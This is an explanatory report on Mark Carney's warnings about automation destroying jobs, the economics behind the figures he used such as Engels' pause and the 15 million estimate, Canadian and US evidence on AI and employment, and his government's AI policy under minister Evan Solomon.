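# Mark Carney on AI and jobs, and Canada's AI policy under his government

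## Carney's career and his first warning about automation, to 2017

Mark Carney, a Canadian economist who ran two central banks before he entered politics, has been prime minister of Canada since March 2025. His government promotes the spread of artificial intelligence (AI). A decade earlier, as governor of the Bank of England, he warned that new technology would destroy jobs well before other jobs replaced them.

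Carney was born in Fort Smith in the Northwest Territories, studied economics at Harvard and received a doctorate from Oxford in 1995. The Bank of England's official biography, *Mark Carney*, lists thirteen years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, a post as deputy governor of the Bank of Canada from August 2003, and a senior post in Canada's finance ministry from November 2004. He was governor of the Bank of Canada from 1 February 2008 to June 2013, and of the Bank of England from 1 July 2013 to 15 March 2020. While governor of the Bank of England, he also chaired its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, and the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation, according to the ECB's *Mark Carney*.

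A central bank has a practical reason to follow automation. Its main task is to keep inflation near a target (2% in Britain), inflation depends heavily on wages, and a bank that misjudged how technology was affecting wages would set the wrong interest rate. Normally, when unemployment falls, employers have to pay more and prices rise too. If firms can cheaply replace workers with machines, workers lose bargaining power, and pay may stay flat even when unemployment is low. Andy Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, estimated the effect of weaker pay growth in *Labour's share* (2015), a speech to Britain's Trades Union Congress that November. The Bank's forecast assumed that pay would catch up with productivity after years of lagging behind it. When Haldane reran the forecast without the catch-up, pay growth three years out was about 3¼% instead of 4½%, and inflation settled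 near 1.6%, below the target.

Carney (2014) had given the same unions a plainer reason a year earlier, telling them that employment is "essential to personal fulfilment and human dignity".

Haldane held the labour share flat in the rerun. This is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. By his figures, it had fallen in Britain from around 58% to 53% since 2009.

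Carney's speeches repeatedly refer to the "fourth industrial revolution", the current wave of change from AI, automation and interconnection that follows those of steam, electrification and computing. Carney used the phrase in that sense, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Annual Whitaker Lecture* (2018). Haldane thought its defining feature would be machines that both think and act, and so compete with a much wider range of human skills than earlier machines did.

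Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. Economists have argued about it for two centuries, and Haldane framed the argument in terms of two opposing effects. Displacement, the more obvious one, happens when a machine takes over a worker's job. Compensation happens when cheaper production lowers prices and people spend what they save on other goods and services, whose producers then need more staff. Counting only displacement assumes a fixed amount of work, an error economists call the lump of labour fallacy. Britain's long-run record supports the compensation effect. About half the population has jobs now, as in the early nineteenth century, while output per worker has grown by about 1.1% a year since 1750 and real wages (wages after inflation) by 0.9%.

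Those averages cover more than 250 years, though, and a working life lasts perhaps 45. Carney was concerned about how long displacement can outpace the creation of new jobs.

### Engels' pause

The best-known case of a long delay between growth in output and growth in wages comes from Britain's first industrial revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

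Allen's explanation centres on profits. New techniques raised the demand for capital, which raised the return on it. Factory owners took most of the gain and saved a good part of it, and their savings paid for more machines and buildings. By about the middle of the century, the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required, and from then on wages rose with productivity. Allen's later *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021) stressed the competition between factories and the cottage producers they undercut, and argued that wages and productivity have diverged again since the 1970s.

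Carney took up the idea using the Bank of England's long-run data. The slides for *The Future of Work* (Carney, 2018) include a chart of output per worker and the real wage from 1770 to 1870, in ten-year averages. The period when output per worker grew faster than the real wage is labelled "Engels' pause".

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, re-examined the dataset behind that chart and found a smaller gap. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12%. The gap widened over the next two decades and had mostly closed by 1850. Crafts also recalculated Allen's figure of 46% and got 39%.

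The larger disagreement is over the labour share, and it turns on a choice of price index. The share can be written as

labour share = wL / pY = (w/p) / (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price level and Y real output. For the formula to work, p has to be the price of everything the economy produces. Allen, who lacked that series, used the cost of what workers bought. The two diverged because British exports such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper fast. In Allen's series the labour share falls from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860. With the other price index, Crafts has it rising to 60.2%. Profits did take a growing part of national income, but at the expense of landowners' rents. On this reading wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, at a little under 0.4% a year up to 1830, and because the population was growing unusually fast. Crafts concluded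 that economists who want a precedent for AI cutting into labour's share should look elsewhere.

In both accounts, for about sixty years, what workers could buy grew more slowly than what they produced. Engels' pause therefore supports a warning about wages much better than a warning about jobs, because it does not show that machines left large numbers of people without work. Another of Carney's 2018 slides is headed "Little evidence of technological unemployment over long term".

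### The Liverpool lecture

Carney warned about automation's effect on jobs in the Roscoe Lecture, a public lecture he gave in Liverpool on 5 December 2016. It drew an audience of over 1,000, according to Liverpool John Moores University's *Isolation and detachment must be tackled* (2016). The lecture's title, *The Spectre of Monetarism* (Carney, 2016), plays on Karl Marx's line about the spectre of communism. Most of the lecture defends the Bank of England's very low interest rates against the charge that they had enriched the wealthy. Carney raised automation as part of his explanation of why so many people in rich countries had lost faith in open markets.

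Carney began with what he called the first lost decade since the 1860s. Over the previous ten years, British real earnings had grown at their slowest rate since the mid-nineteenth century, and the economy was 16% below its trend from before the 2008 financial crisis. A typical person born in the 1980s or 1990s had earned £8,000 less during their twenties than the previous generation. Carney compared Northern Rock, a British bank that failed in 2007, to Overend Gurney, which failed in 1866, and Uber and machine learning to the spinning jenny and the steam engine.

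The parallel is loose. The spinning jenny dates from the 1760s, and on Allen's figures Engels' pause was over by the 1860s. The lost decade is also doubtful evidence of automation. If machines had been replacing British workers quickly, output per worker should have been rising, but it had barely moved for years. Carney blamed weak productivity for weak pay and called the causes of weak productivity poorly understood. Jobs were not disappearing either, since he told the same audience that the proportion of people in work was the highest on record. The lost decade explains why his listeners were anxious and why a further shock to work would be badly received, but the claim about technology needs other evidence.

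Carney said that every technological revolution "mercilessly destroys jobs and livelihoods – and therefore identities" well before new ones emerge. He gave three examples: the industrial revolution's destruction of farm work and cottage industry, the later shift from manufacturing to services, and the loss, then under way, of middle-class service jobs to machine learning (software that learns from data) and to suppliers abroad. A weaver or machinist who loses a trade loses a place in the town as well as a wage, and a different job for someone else twenty years later restores neither. Carney thought economists had been too slow to admit this about both trade and technology. He did not estimate how long new jobs would take to emerge this time.

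### Where the 15 million came from

Just before that passage, Carney said that up to 15 million British jobs could be automated over time, which is the number people remember. He credited the estimate to Haldane, who explained the method in a 2015 speech.

Two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, had assigned each occupation in the United States a probability that machines could take it over during the next few decades. Bank staff matched those probabilities to British occupations, multiplied each one by the number of people in the occupation, and added up the results. Haldane quoted odds from a BBC tool that gave an accountant's job a 95% chance of automation and a hairdresser's 33%. At those odds, 100,000 accountants would add 95,000 jobs to the total, and 100,000 hairdressers would add 33,000.

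The total is therefore an expected value that includes contributions from even fairly safe occupations, not just those likely to be automated. The Bank put 35% of British employment in the high-risk group, where the probability of automation exceeded 66%. *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England* (Chu, 2015) gives a figure of about 31.2 million people in work, so that group comes to roughly 11 million.

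Haldane called the result a broad-brush estimate of jobs "potentially automatable", and the qualification carries a lot of weight:

- It has no date. Frey and Osborne's horizon was a few decades, and Carney's "over time" is vaguer still.
- It measures exposure, which is different from loss. A machine may be able to do a job and still cost more than the person who does it, or it may take over some of the tasks and leave the job in place.
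- It is a gross figure. The method has no term for the jobs that the compensation effect would create, so nobody can read a rise in unemployment off it.

Haldane added that all such projections "may be far too pessimistic". An early reply, City AM's *We've nothing to fear from job-killing automation*, noted that 15 million was about half of everyone in work and argued that the pace of change would be manageable. Carney kept Haldane's qualifiers, "up to" and "could", but his next sentence was the one about merciless destruction, so a listener could easily have mistaken an estimate of jobs exposed to automation for a forecast of jobs lost. He later used a much lower figure, speaking in Dublin in 2018 of a threat to about a tenth of British jobs, according to the Gazette.

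Carney and Haldane also differed on who was most exposed to automation. Carney spoke of middle-class service work. Haldane calculated that lower-paid jobs were more likely to be automated, so technology might act "like a regressive income tax on the unskilled".

### What Carney proposed in 2016

Near the end of the lecture, Carney said that free-trading societies that want to prosper have to begin by redistributing "some of the gains from trade and technology", and should then retrain and reconnect all their citizens. He explained in an endnote that free trade makes a country better off in the sense that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. He wrote that whether the winners ever do so is an open question. He applied this reasoning to technology without arguing the point separately.

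Carney immediately qualified the proposal. He said that governments had limited money, that people needed incentives to work, and that "fostering dependency on the state" would not give them more control over their lives, though a safety net had to cushion the shock. He did not specify an amount of money or a new benefit. The most concrete part of the proposal was about company tax. Carney wanted multinational firms to pay tax somewhere, backed the G20's project against shifting profits to low-tax countries, and suggested that G20 members at least consider a minimum tax on reported earnings, an idea he took from the American economist Larry Summers.

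Carney said that retraining had to be continual and open to all workers because technology and trade would keep changing. He also hoped for "mass employment through mass creativity", in which online platforms such as Etsy and Alibaba would let very small producers sell to the world. The G20 could help them by agreeing free trade for small and medium-sized firms. This was the weakest part of the programme, because Carney didn't estimate how many people could make a living that way and had observed in the same lecture that global markets and technology magnify the rewards of superstars.

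In his 2015 speech, Haldane had considered retraining and redistribution, as well as two ideas that Carney did not take up. These were shorter working weeks, about which Haldane was doubtful, and forms of company ownership that would give workers a share in the returns from robots.

Carney acknowledged that most of what he proposed lay outside the Bank's remit. By law, monetary policy targets national inflation, with growth and employment secondary, and the Bank cannot set an interest rate for a single region or industry. He told the audience that long-run prosperity depended on elected representatives and ultimately on private firms.

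## The 2018 speeches on AI and the future of work

In 2018 Carney expanded the Liverpool passage on automation into a full argument and delivered it three times. He gave the first version on 12 April in Toronto, at the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank. According to New Equipment Digest's *Tech Upheaval Means a 'Massacre of the Dilberts'*, he said many "routine cognitive jobs" were at risk and predicted a "massacre of the Dilberts", a reference to the office workers in an American comic strip. He also compared the present with Karl Marx's time, when factories and steam power were upending older trades.

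Carney gave the fullest version in Dublin on 14 September as the Whitaker Lecture. The lecture commemorates T.K. Whitaker, the civil servant who helped open Ireland's economy to exports after 1958. On 23 October, Carney returned to Toronto to give *AI and the Global Economy* (Carney, 2018) at a university conference on machine learning. About half of that talk dealt with AI in banking and financial markets.

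His forecast stayed the same throughout. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's summary of the Dublin lecture, technology would eventually create jobs and raise wages, but a period of unemployment, dislocation and rising inequality would probably come first. He had mostly asserted this in Liverpool, but in 2018 he explained how it would happen and gave some figures.

### Destruction, productivity and creation

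Carney took the mechanism from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, according to *Carney (2018): The Future of Work (Whitaker Lecture)*, an online summary of the Dublin text. Acemoglu and Restrepo separate three effects of technology on work.

Suppose an insurance office employs 100 clerks, and new software that reads claim forms lets 60 do the same work. The destruction effect is the loss of 40 jobs and the downward pressure on pay as the 40 clerks look for work. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction, because each claim costs less to process. Premiums fall, customers buy more insurance or spend the savings elsewhere, and the remaining clerks can eventually earn more. The creation effect is the new tasks that appear, such as auditing the software or insuring firms against hackers.

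In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, spending divides equally among all tasks, and the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people perform. It follows that

real wage = (fraction of tasks that people perform) × (output per worker)

If people perform 60% of tasks and machines take over a tenth of those, people are left with 54%. Output per worker then has to rise by more than 11% to keep wages from falling. If it rises by only 5%, wages drop by about 5.5%. If new tasks later bring people's share back to 60%, wages end up 5% above where they started. Wages therefore fall most when a machine is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, because workers lose the task and output hardly rises.

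Carney argued that job destruction tends to outweigh the productivity effect over the medium term, and that job creation has eventually made up the loss. The equation does not imply that order or any particular delay. He based both on history, mainly Engels' pause, so the doubts about that episode also apply to this part of his argument.

### Who owns the machines

When machines replace workers, income moves from wages to the owners of capital. Whether this makes a country more unequal depends on how widely ownership is spread. Carney said in Dublin that if a few people own most of the capital, "increasing automation will push up inequality by construction".

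A made-up case shows why. Let the richest tenth of households receive 25% of all wages and 60% of all income from capital:

top tenth's share of income = 0.25 × labour share + 0.60 × capital share

With a labour share of 60%, the top tenth receives 39% of national income. If automation cuts the labour share to 55%, its share rises to 40.75%, even though nobody's share of wages or of capital has changed. If every household owned the same amount of capital, the top tenth would receive 10% of capital income, and the same automation would lower its share of national income from 19% to 18.25%.

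The gap can also be self-reinforcing, since rich households save more of what they earn and use those savings to buy more capital. Carney traced this reasoning to Marx and to the Polish economist Michał Kalecki.

As evidence he cited the International Monetary Fund's finding that technology was the largest contributor to the falling labour share in advanced economies. In Britain and Ireland, however, the labour share had stayed roughly flat over twenty years. (Haldane's figure of a five-point fall covered only the years since 2009.) Carney also titled a slide "UK inequality high but stable". He was therefore predicting a rise in UK inequality that had not yet appeared in the data.

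### Scope, scale and speed

Carney used three tests to judge whether the fourth industrial revolution would differ from earlier ones. One was scope, and he thought it might differ there. Earlier machines mostly replaced manual labour, but AI could also replace mental work, and the jobs affected would range from low-skilled to high-skilled, according to The Irish Times.

The estimates Carney showed for the share of jobs at risk by 2030 ranged from 9% to 50%. The highest came from Frey and Osborne and the lowest from Melanie Arntz and colleagues, while the accountancy firm PwC's was near 30%. The highest and lowest estimates differ mostly because the studies scored different things.

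Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, so a score of 95% for bookkeeping puts all 100 bookkeepers in a town at high risk. Arntz and colleagues started from surveys of what individual workers do. Perhaps 15 of those bookkeepers spend the whole day entering invoices, while the other 85 also advise clients, chase errors and train colleagues. Only the 15 would then count as high risk. Across the economy, this method lowers the estimated share of jobs at high risk from about half to about a tenth. Carney also pointed out that Frey and Osborne had not considered cost.

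He preferred an estimate from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose researchers also looked at tasks. It put about 10% of British jobs and 15% of Irish jobs at high risk, with Canada slightly above Britain. In 2015, the Bank of England had put 35% of British jobs at high risk. The OECD's figure is lower because its method was different. Even 10% would be a large change, since the hardest-hit industries in earlier revolutions saw their share of employment fall by 10 to 20 percentage points.

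Gulf Times reported that technology "could destroy" 10% of British jobs, which it calculated as 3.2 million roles based on official employment of about 32 million. The Herald reported that about 10% of jobs "will disappear". Both newspapers described exposure to automation as job loss, a confusion that the 15 million figure had also encouraged.

Speed was the most worrying of the three tests, and the one with the thinnest evidence. Carney compared how long employment had taken to move between farming, manufacturing and services in each revolution:

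| Revolution | Period on Carney's slides | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1817–1871 | 54 |
| Second | 1871–1937 | 66 |
| Third | 1973–2007 | 34 |
| Fourth (April and September) | 2018–2030 | 12 |
| Fourth (October) | 2018–? | "20 years?" |

If 10% of jobs move over 54 years, about 0.2% of all jobs move each year, compared with 0.5% over 20 years and more than 0.8% over 12. A slow shift can happen largely through retirement, as older weavers stop work and their children learn something else, but a fast one displaces people in the middle of their careers. Carney warned in Dublin that such workers, who also live longer than their predecessors did, "may not have the option of retiring", according to the Gazette.

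The first three periods are historical, but the fourth is a guess, which is why it could grow from 12 years to 20 between September and October. Carney supported the guess with research showing that new technologies now reach countries sooner after their invention than steamships or railways did. That is a reason to expect faster change, but it is weak evidence about jobs, since a firm can buy a technology years before it reorganises its staff around it.

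### What interest rates could do

Automation could affect inflation in three ways. If machines reduce the demand for workers, more people compete for each job and inflation falls. Workers' weaker bargaining power also lowers inflation. But if displaced workers lack the skills that employers want, they put little downward pressure on pay, and inflation can pick up while unemployment is still high. A central bank that mistook this unemployment for ordinary slack would keep interest rates too low.

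Carney argued that monetary policy should let the structural change happen, without speeding it up or trying to offset it. The Bank could revise its estimates of the interest rate and the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation, but lower interest rates could not give displaced workers new skills.

Suppose automation kept total hours worked in Britain 2% lower for 30 years. If this came entirely from lost jobs rather than shorter working weeks, it would mean about 640,000 fewer jobs. That is a fifth of the number reported in the newspapers, but the loss would last for most of a working life.

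### The remedies and the missing one

Carney organised his remedies by institution, and set them beside what the same institutions had done in earlier revolutions.

| Institution | Earlier revolutions | Carney's proposals in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Primary, secondary, technical and university education | A fourth, "quaternary" stage in mid-career, tied to the welfare system; universal support for retraining, on the model of Singapore's SkillsFuture |
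| Labour market | Trade unions, friendly societies, co-operatives, minimum wages | "Dependent contractor" status for people who work through platforms such as ride-hailing apps; benefits and customer ratings that workers can take with them |
| Employers | Model villages, higher pay, company pensions | Spot skills gaps early; retrain staff, including those who will leave; look for AI that assists workers |
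| Social insurance | Unemployment insurance, state pensions, universal healthcare, child benefit | No separate proposal |
| Finance | None listed | More credit for small firms; cheaper payments across borders |

The mid-career stage is the most original of these. People now receive nearly all their formal education before the age of 25, which made sense when they could practise one trade for their whole working lives. Carney did not say what the new stage would cost or who would pay trainees' living expenses.

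The main objection to the speeches relates to the empty cell in the social insurance row. Carney named unequal ownership of capital as the reason automation raises inequality, but proposed nothing that would change who owns it. *Carney (2018): The Future of Work (Whitaker Lecture)* makes this criticism from the standpoint of Georgists, who want to tax land value, and notes that he proposed neither a wealth tax nor a basic income. In the equation for the top tenth, training and new tasks can hold up the labour share, but they don't change the 60%. *When the Bank of England starts worrying about Marxism and robots*, a commentary on the April speech, objects instead that Carney expected states and employers to build the new institutions and left local communities only to adapt.

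There are some replies to the point about ownership. Skills are a kind of capital that workers own, and in April Carney had proposed to "equalise incentives for human capital and physical investment", so that a firm would gain as much from training a person as from buying a machine. His historical examples also include unions and minimum wages, which raise workers' share of the surplus without changing who owns firms. Two years earlier, in Liverpool, he had also called for redistribution.

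Carney's replies show that he had ways to slow the shift of income towards capital, but none for dealing with it if it happened anyway. The limits of a central banker's job are a weak excuse for this gap, because mid-career education was no more within the Bank's remit than a wealth tax was, and Haldane had raised worker ownership while at the Bank.

His book *Value(s)* (2021) largely kept this argument about work. The book is mainly about how market prices crowd out other values, and it treats the disruption of work as part of that problem.

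### The forecast against Canadian evidence

By late 2026, two-thirds of Carney's 12-year version of the fourth industrial revolution had passed. Canada is a reasonable place to look for the result, since he gave two of the three speeches there and now governs the country.

The most careful Canadian test so far is *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, by two Statistics Canada economists (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026). They used the monthly Labour Force Survey to follow employees from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025, and sorted occupations into three groups. The first group, which includes data-entry clerks, accountants and software engineers, has high exposure to AI and little scope for AI to assist the worker. The second, which includes doctors and teachers, has high exposure but much more scope for assistance. The third, which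 includes skilled trades, cashiers and chefs, has low exposure.

Employment in the first group grew by about 10% among men and 5% among women. Neither rate differed significantly from growth in the other two groups, whereas the first group should have fallen behind if AI were destroying jobs on a large scale. Job vacancies also fell at a similar pace in high-risk and low-exposure occupations.

Young people did worse than older workers in all three groups. Employment rose by about 5% among those aged 15 to 29, while their population grew by 9%. Among those aged 30 to 49, employment rose by 10% and population by 11%. Jobs per person therefore fell by nearly 4% for the younger group and about 1% for the older one. Since the weakness did not follow exposure to AI, something else probably explains most of it. Programming is the exception, because the number of coders under 30 stagnated and the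 gains went to those aged 30 to 49.

The comparison could still miss some harm. Cashiers count as having low exposure to AI, but older kinds of automation threaten them, so the third group is an imperfect control. AI use was also still limited. The share of Canadian businesses using it to produce goods or services doubled, but only from 6% to 12%. About 6% of those users, or fewer than one in a hundred Canadian businesses, reported cutting staff because of it. The MoneySense headline *StatCan says Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring* is consistent with these figures.

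Researchers at the Bank of Canada, which Carney once led, had less reassuring results when they studied unemployed people instead of existing jobs. From 2015 to 2019, the rates at which unemployed people from the occupations most and least exposed to AI found work differed by 2.2 percentage points. By 2025, the rate for the most exposed group was 13.9 points lower, according to The Logic. People in the two groups lost or left jobs at nearly the same rate.

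These results are compatible. If a firm keeps its accountants but stops recruiting new ones, total employment barely changes for several years, but unemployed accountants immediately have fewer jobs to apply for. The Bank's researchers cautioned that they had not shown that AI alone was the cause.

A weak economy is the main rival explanation. CSLS's *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, found that slower growth clearly accounts for part of the deterioration. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's Business Data Lab (2026) reports that youth unemployment averaged 13.8% in 2025, roughly its 35-year average, though it had reached that level without a recession. The rate fell from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026, while AI was still spreading.

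The evidence of harm to beginners is stronger in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. They found no such fall among experienced workers. The losses were concentrated where AI does the task itself, and affected the number of jobs more than pay.

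The Chinese commentator 冷眸 (2026) reports in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* that an August 2026 update put a simpler version of the gap at 19% in June 2026, up from about 15% a year earlier. The update also came with more caveats: the gap shrinks after controlling for education, part of the trend predates generative AI, and some national surveys show a smaller difference.

*You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records instead of data from one company's clients. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The drop in hiring began immediately, which casts some doubt on AI as the cause, since few firms could have reorganised around it within months. According to Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hires of young people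 in France have also fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI heavily looks much like employment at other firms.

The 12-year version of Carney's forecast looks too fast for Canada, but the 20-year version could still prove right. The harm that appears in the American data falls on people at the start of their careers. Carney worried more about established workers losing a trade and the identity that went with it. His main remedy, mid-career education, would do little for people just starting out.

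Economists at TD, one of Canada's largest banks, expect gradual change. According to BNN Bloomberg's *TD Economics sees AI-induced 'job apocalypse' as unlikely despite concerns* (2026), they argue that AI would displace workers on a mass scale only if it could work autonomously, were cheap enough and spread quickly across companies. AI agents already meet the first condition in a good deal of software work, so the forecast depends increasingly on the other two. In TD's downside scenario, AI adds between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points to unemployment by the early 2030s. The top of that range is close to the 1.5 points that TD Economics earlier estimated Canada's cooling labour market had added over two years.

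The two shocks could also arrive together. Billy-Ochieng' (2026) argues in *Canadian Labour Market & Recession Risk in the Age of AI* that firms tend to reorganise in recessions, when they most need to cut costs. Canadian employers have so far been slow to lay off workers, but that could change in a downturn if cheap AI is available.

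## A ministry for AI and a delayed strategy, May 2025 to May 2026

Carney inherited an AI policy that had succeeded in producing research but done poorly at getting Canadians to use AI. In 2017 Canada became the first country to launch a national AI strategy. According to Decoder.ca's *Ottawa Reboots AI Strategy With New Task Force* (2025), that strategy seeded three research institutes, Amii in Alberta, Mila in Quebec and Vector in Ontario. The 2021 federal budget renewed it with C$443.8 million, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*. The 2024 budget added C$2.4 billion, mostly for compute (the chips, data centres and cloud services that AI runs on). Funding from that year also launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models and tracks their risks. In October 2025 the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM reported figures from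 the C.D. Howe Institute, a think tank, showing that Canada ranked second in the world for top-tier AI researchers but 20th among OECD countries for AI adoption in 2023.

Canada also had no AI statute. Justin Trudeau's government had proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with record-keeping, transparency and monitoring duties for "high-impact" systems. The bill died when Trudeau prorogued Parliament (Osman, 2026, *Solomon says new laws will address Canada’s AI trust deficit*). That left a voluntary code of conduct with similar provisions, which 46 firms had signed by June 2026.

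### The new minister

During the 2025 election campaign, Carney called AI a key pillar of his plan to transform the economy, according to Queen's University's *Available Expert* (2025). The Liberals promised to invest in AI training, adoption and commercialisation, as Cochrane Eagle's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025) reported. Darpan Magazine reported that they also promised an office of digital transformation that would use AI to make government more efficient.

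On 13 May 2025 Carney created the post of minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation and gave it to Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster who had entered Parliament two weeks earlier. According to Daily Hive (2025), the public broadcaster CBC fired Solomon in 2015 after the Toronto Star alleged that he had brokered art deals with people he also dealt with as a journalist, including Carney.

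Solomon has a ministerial title but no department of his own. Under Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support* (2025), he relies on the staff of the industry department, usually called Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), whose minister was Mélanie Joly. AI programmes are therefore part of ISED's budget. Solomon did take over one spending body from Joly, the federal development agency for southern Ontario, through Canada Gazette's *Order Transferring from the Minister of Industry* (2025), but that agency handles regional development.

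Solomon oversees the privacy law for private companies, but other ministers hold many of the powers that bear on AI. The minister of Canadian identity and culture is responsible for online harms, including those from chatbots, and the justice minister is responsible for criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes. Solomon has said that the Competition Bureau would handle algorithmic pricing. "I just try not to answer for another minister," he told Global News (*In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished?*).

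Jobs policy also falls outside Solomon's portfolio. Patty Hajdu is responsible for it, and the provinces run the schools and universities. The mid-career education that Carney proposed in 2018 would need both Hajdu and the provinces.

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and towards the economic benefits of AI, and that his regulatory work would focus on privacy and data protection. According to CKOM, he argued that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to regulate alone. He said then that the lapsed bill was "not gone", but he later promised not to bring it back.

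His argument works better for rules on how American companies train models, which Canada would struggle to impose, than for rules on how Canadian employers use AI to hire, monitor or dismiss people. Canada has much less need of foreign agreement to set rules for its own employers.

### What Carney said himself

Carney replaced the usual separate instructions to each minister with one letter to the whole cabinet, dated 21 May 2025 (Office of the Prime Minister, 2025). None of the letter's seven priorities mentions AI, but the preamble mentions it twice. Carney wrote that AI and a wave of construction would together let millions of Canadians find rewarding careers, "provided they have timely access to the education and training" they need. He also wrote that government had to become more productive "by deploying AI at scale".

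In the letter, Carney again proposed training, as he had in his 2018 speeches, but he didn't mention the long period of job losses it was originally meant to address. He presented training simply as the way into the new careers.

In June, Carney chaired the G7 summit at Kananaskis, Alberta. The leaders' statement on AI, titled "AI for Prosperity", dealt largely with spreading the technology through public services and smaller firms. Other governments had also been putting more emphasis on adoption. The first global AI summit, in 2023, was about safety, but the agenda was much broader by the Paris summit of February 2025.

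The November 2025 budget committed nearly $1 billion over five years to "large-scale sovereign public AI infrastructure", according to Global News' *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). Sovereign AI means models, data and compute that a country can control under its own laws. Most of the money came from earlier budgets, so the new commitment was much smaller. Brian McQuinn, who studies AI and conflict at the University of Regina, called the sum "fairly small" given what data centres cost.

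The case for sovereignty rests on Canada's dependence on American technology companies. Since 2021, the federal government had spent almost $1.3 billion on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, some of it for defence systems. A Canadian subsidiary of an American company is controlled by its American parent, and so is subject to American law. In September 2025, Solomon said that Canada needed a digital economy "that someone else can't decide to turn off".

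Carney made a similar argument to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. His speech was about the end of the rules-based international order and how middle powers should respond, and he mentioned AI only briefly. He listed it among the fields in which Canada was speeding up investment, and said Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant cloud companies. His government signed AI agreements with Germany, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

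In *Do Neoliberals Dream of AI Growth?* (Perspectives Journal, 2026), Madison Lee objects that this programme relies on trickle-down economics, because public support goes to private companies and workers have to hope that the gains reach them. Lee infers this from several decades of market-friendly policy and has no data on AI itself. But the objection is close to Carney's own 2018 point about concentrated ownership. A sovereign data centre could be under Canadian control and still have very few owners.

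### The thirty-day sprint

At a Montreal conference on 24 September 2025, Solomon promised a "refreshed" national strategy by the end of the year, "almost two years ahead of schedule". He also said Canadians would not embrace AI "if someone's talking only about job losses and displacement", according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025). Carney had talked about job losses and displacement for much of 2018.

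Two consultations informed the strategy. A task force of experts would gather views from their own networks and write recommendations, and the public could answer an online survey from 1 to 31 October.

Critics objected at once to the choice of experts. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists 28 members, 11 of whom worked for companies, including the AI developer Cohere, the Royal Bank of Canada and the venture capital firm Inovia. Seven were academics, mostly in computing, engineering or business. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the group "skewed towards industry voices" and said it had no experts in labour and employment. It did have one researcher from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), whom the government assigned to education and skills. In a letter to Solomon published that November, the union asked for more members, including researchers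 who study how AI affects work (CUPE 2025).

The group at first had no Black members either. Scassa recalls in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government hurriedly added a law student after Black academics complained.

About forty organisations, including Amnesty International's Canadian sections, boycotted the consultation. In an open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, they called for an extension of the deadline to 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a survey without leading questions. When the government did not extend the deadline, they opened a rival People's Consultation on AI in January.

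A spokesperson for Solomon answered that the task force had "a diverse group of folks from across Canada as well as across sectors". This reply addressed geography and employers but not expertise, which was Scassa's complaint. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, liked the urgency because Canada had always been slow to adopt new technology, although he too thought the membership leaned towards industry.

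The members' own reports are a better defence of the task force. Michael Geist, another Ottawa law professor, had doubted the group from the start, but after examining its 32 reports he credited the members with candid advice in *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026). Although the panel was industry-heavy, he found real disagreement among its members, especially over regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, while others thought broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms.

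### What the public told the government

The survey drew over 11,300 respondents, the most in ISED's history. They gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, so the average respondent answered fewer than six. Respondents were volunteers, and more than a third of those who named their sector worked in technology. The results are therefore a poor measure of how many Canadians hold a view, but they show which worries respondents chose to write down.

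ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the summary released in early February, lists job displacement as a concern under adoption, safety and trust, and education. Respondents wanted AI to enhance workers' expertise without replacing it, and some preferred spending on social safety nets to pursuing global dominance.

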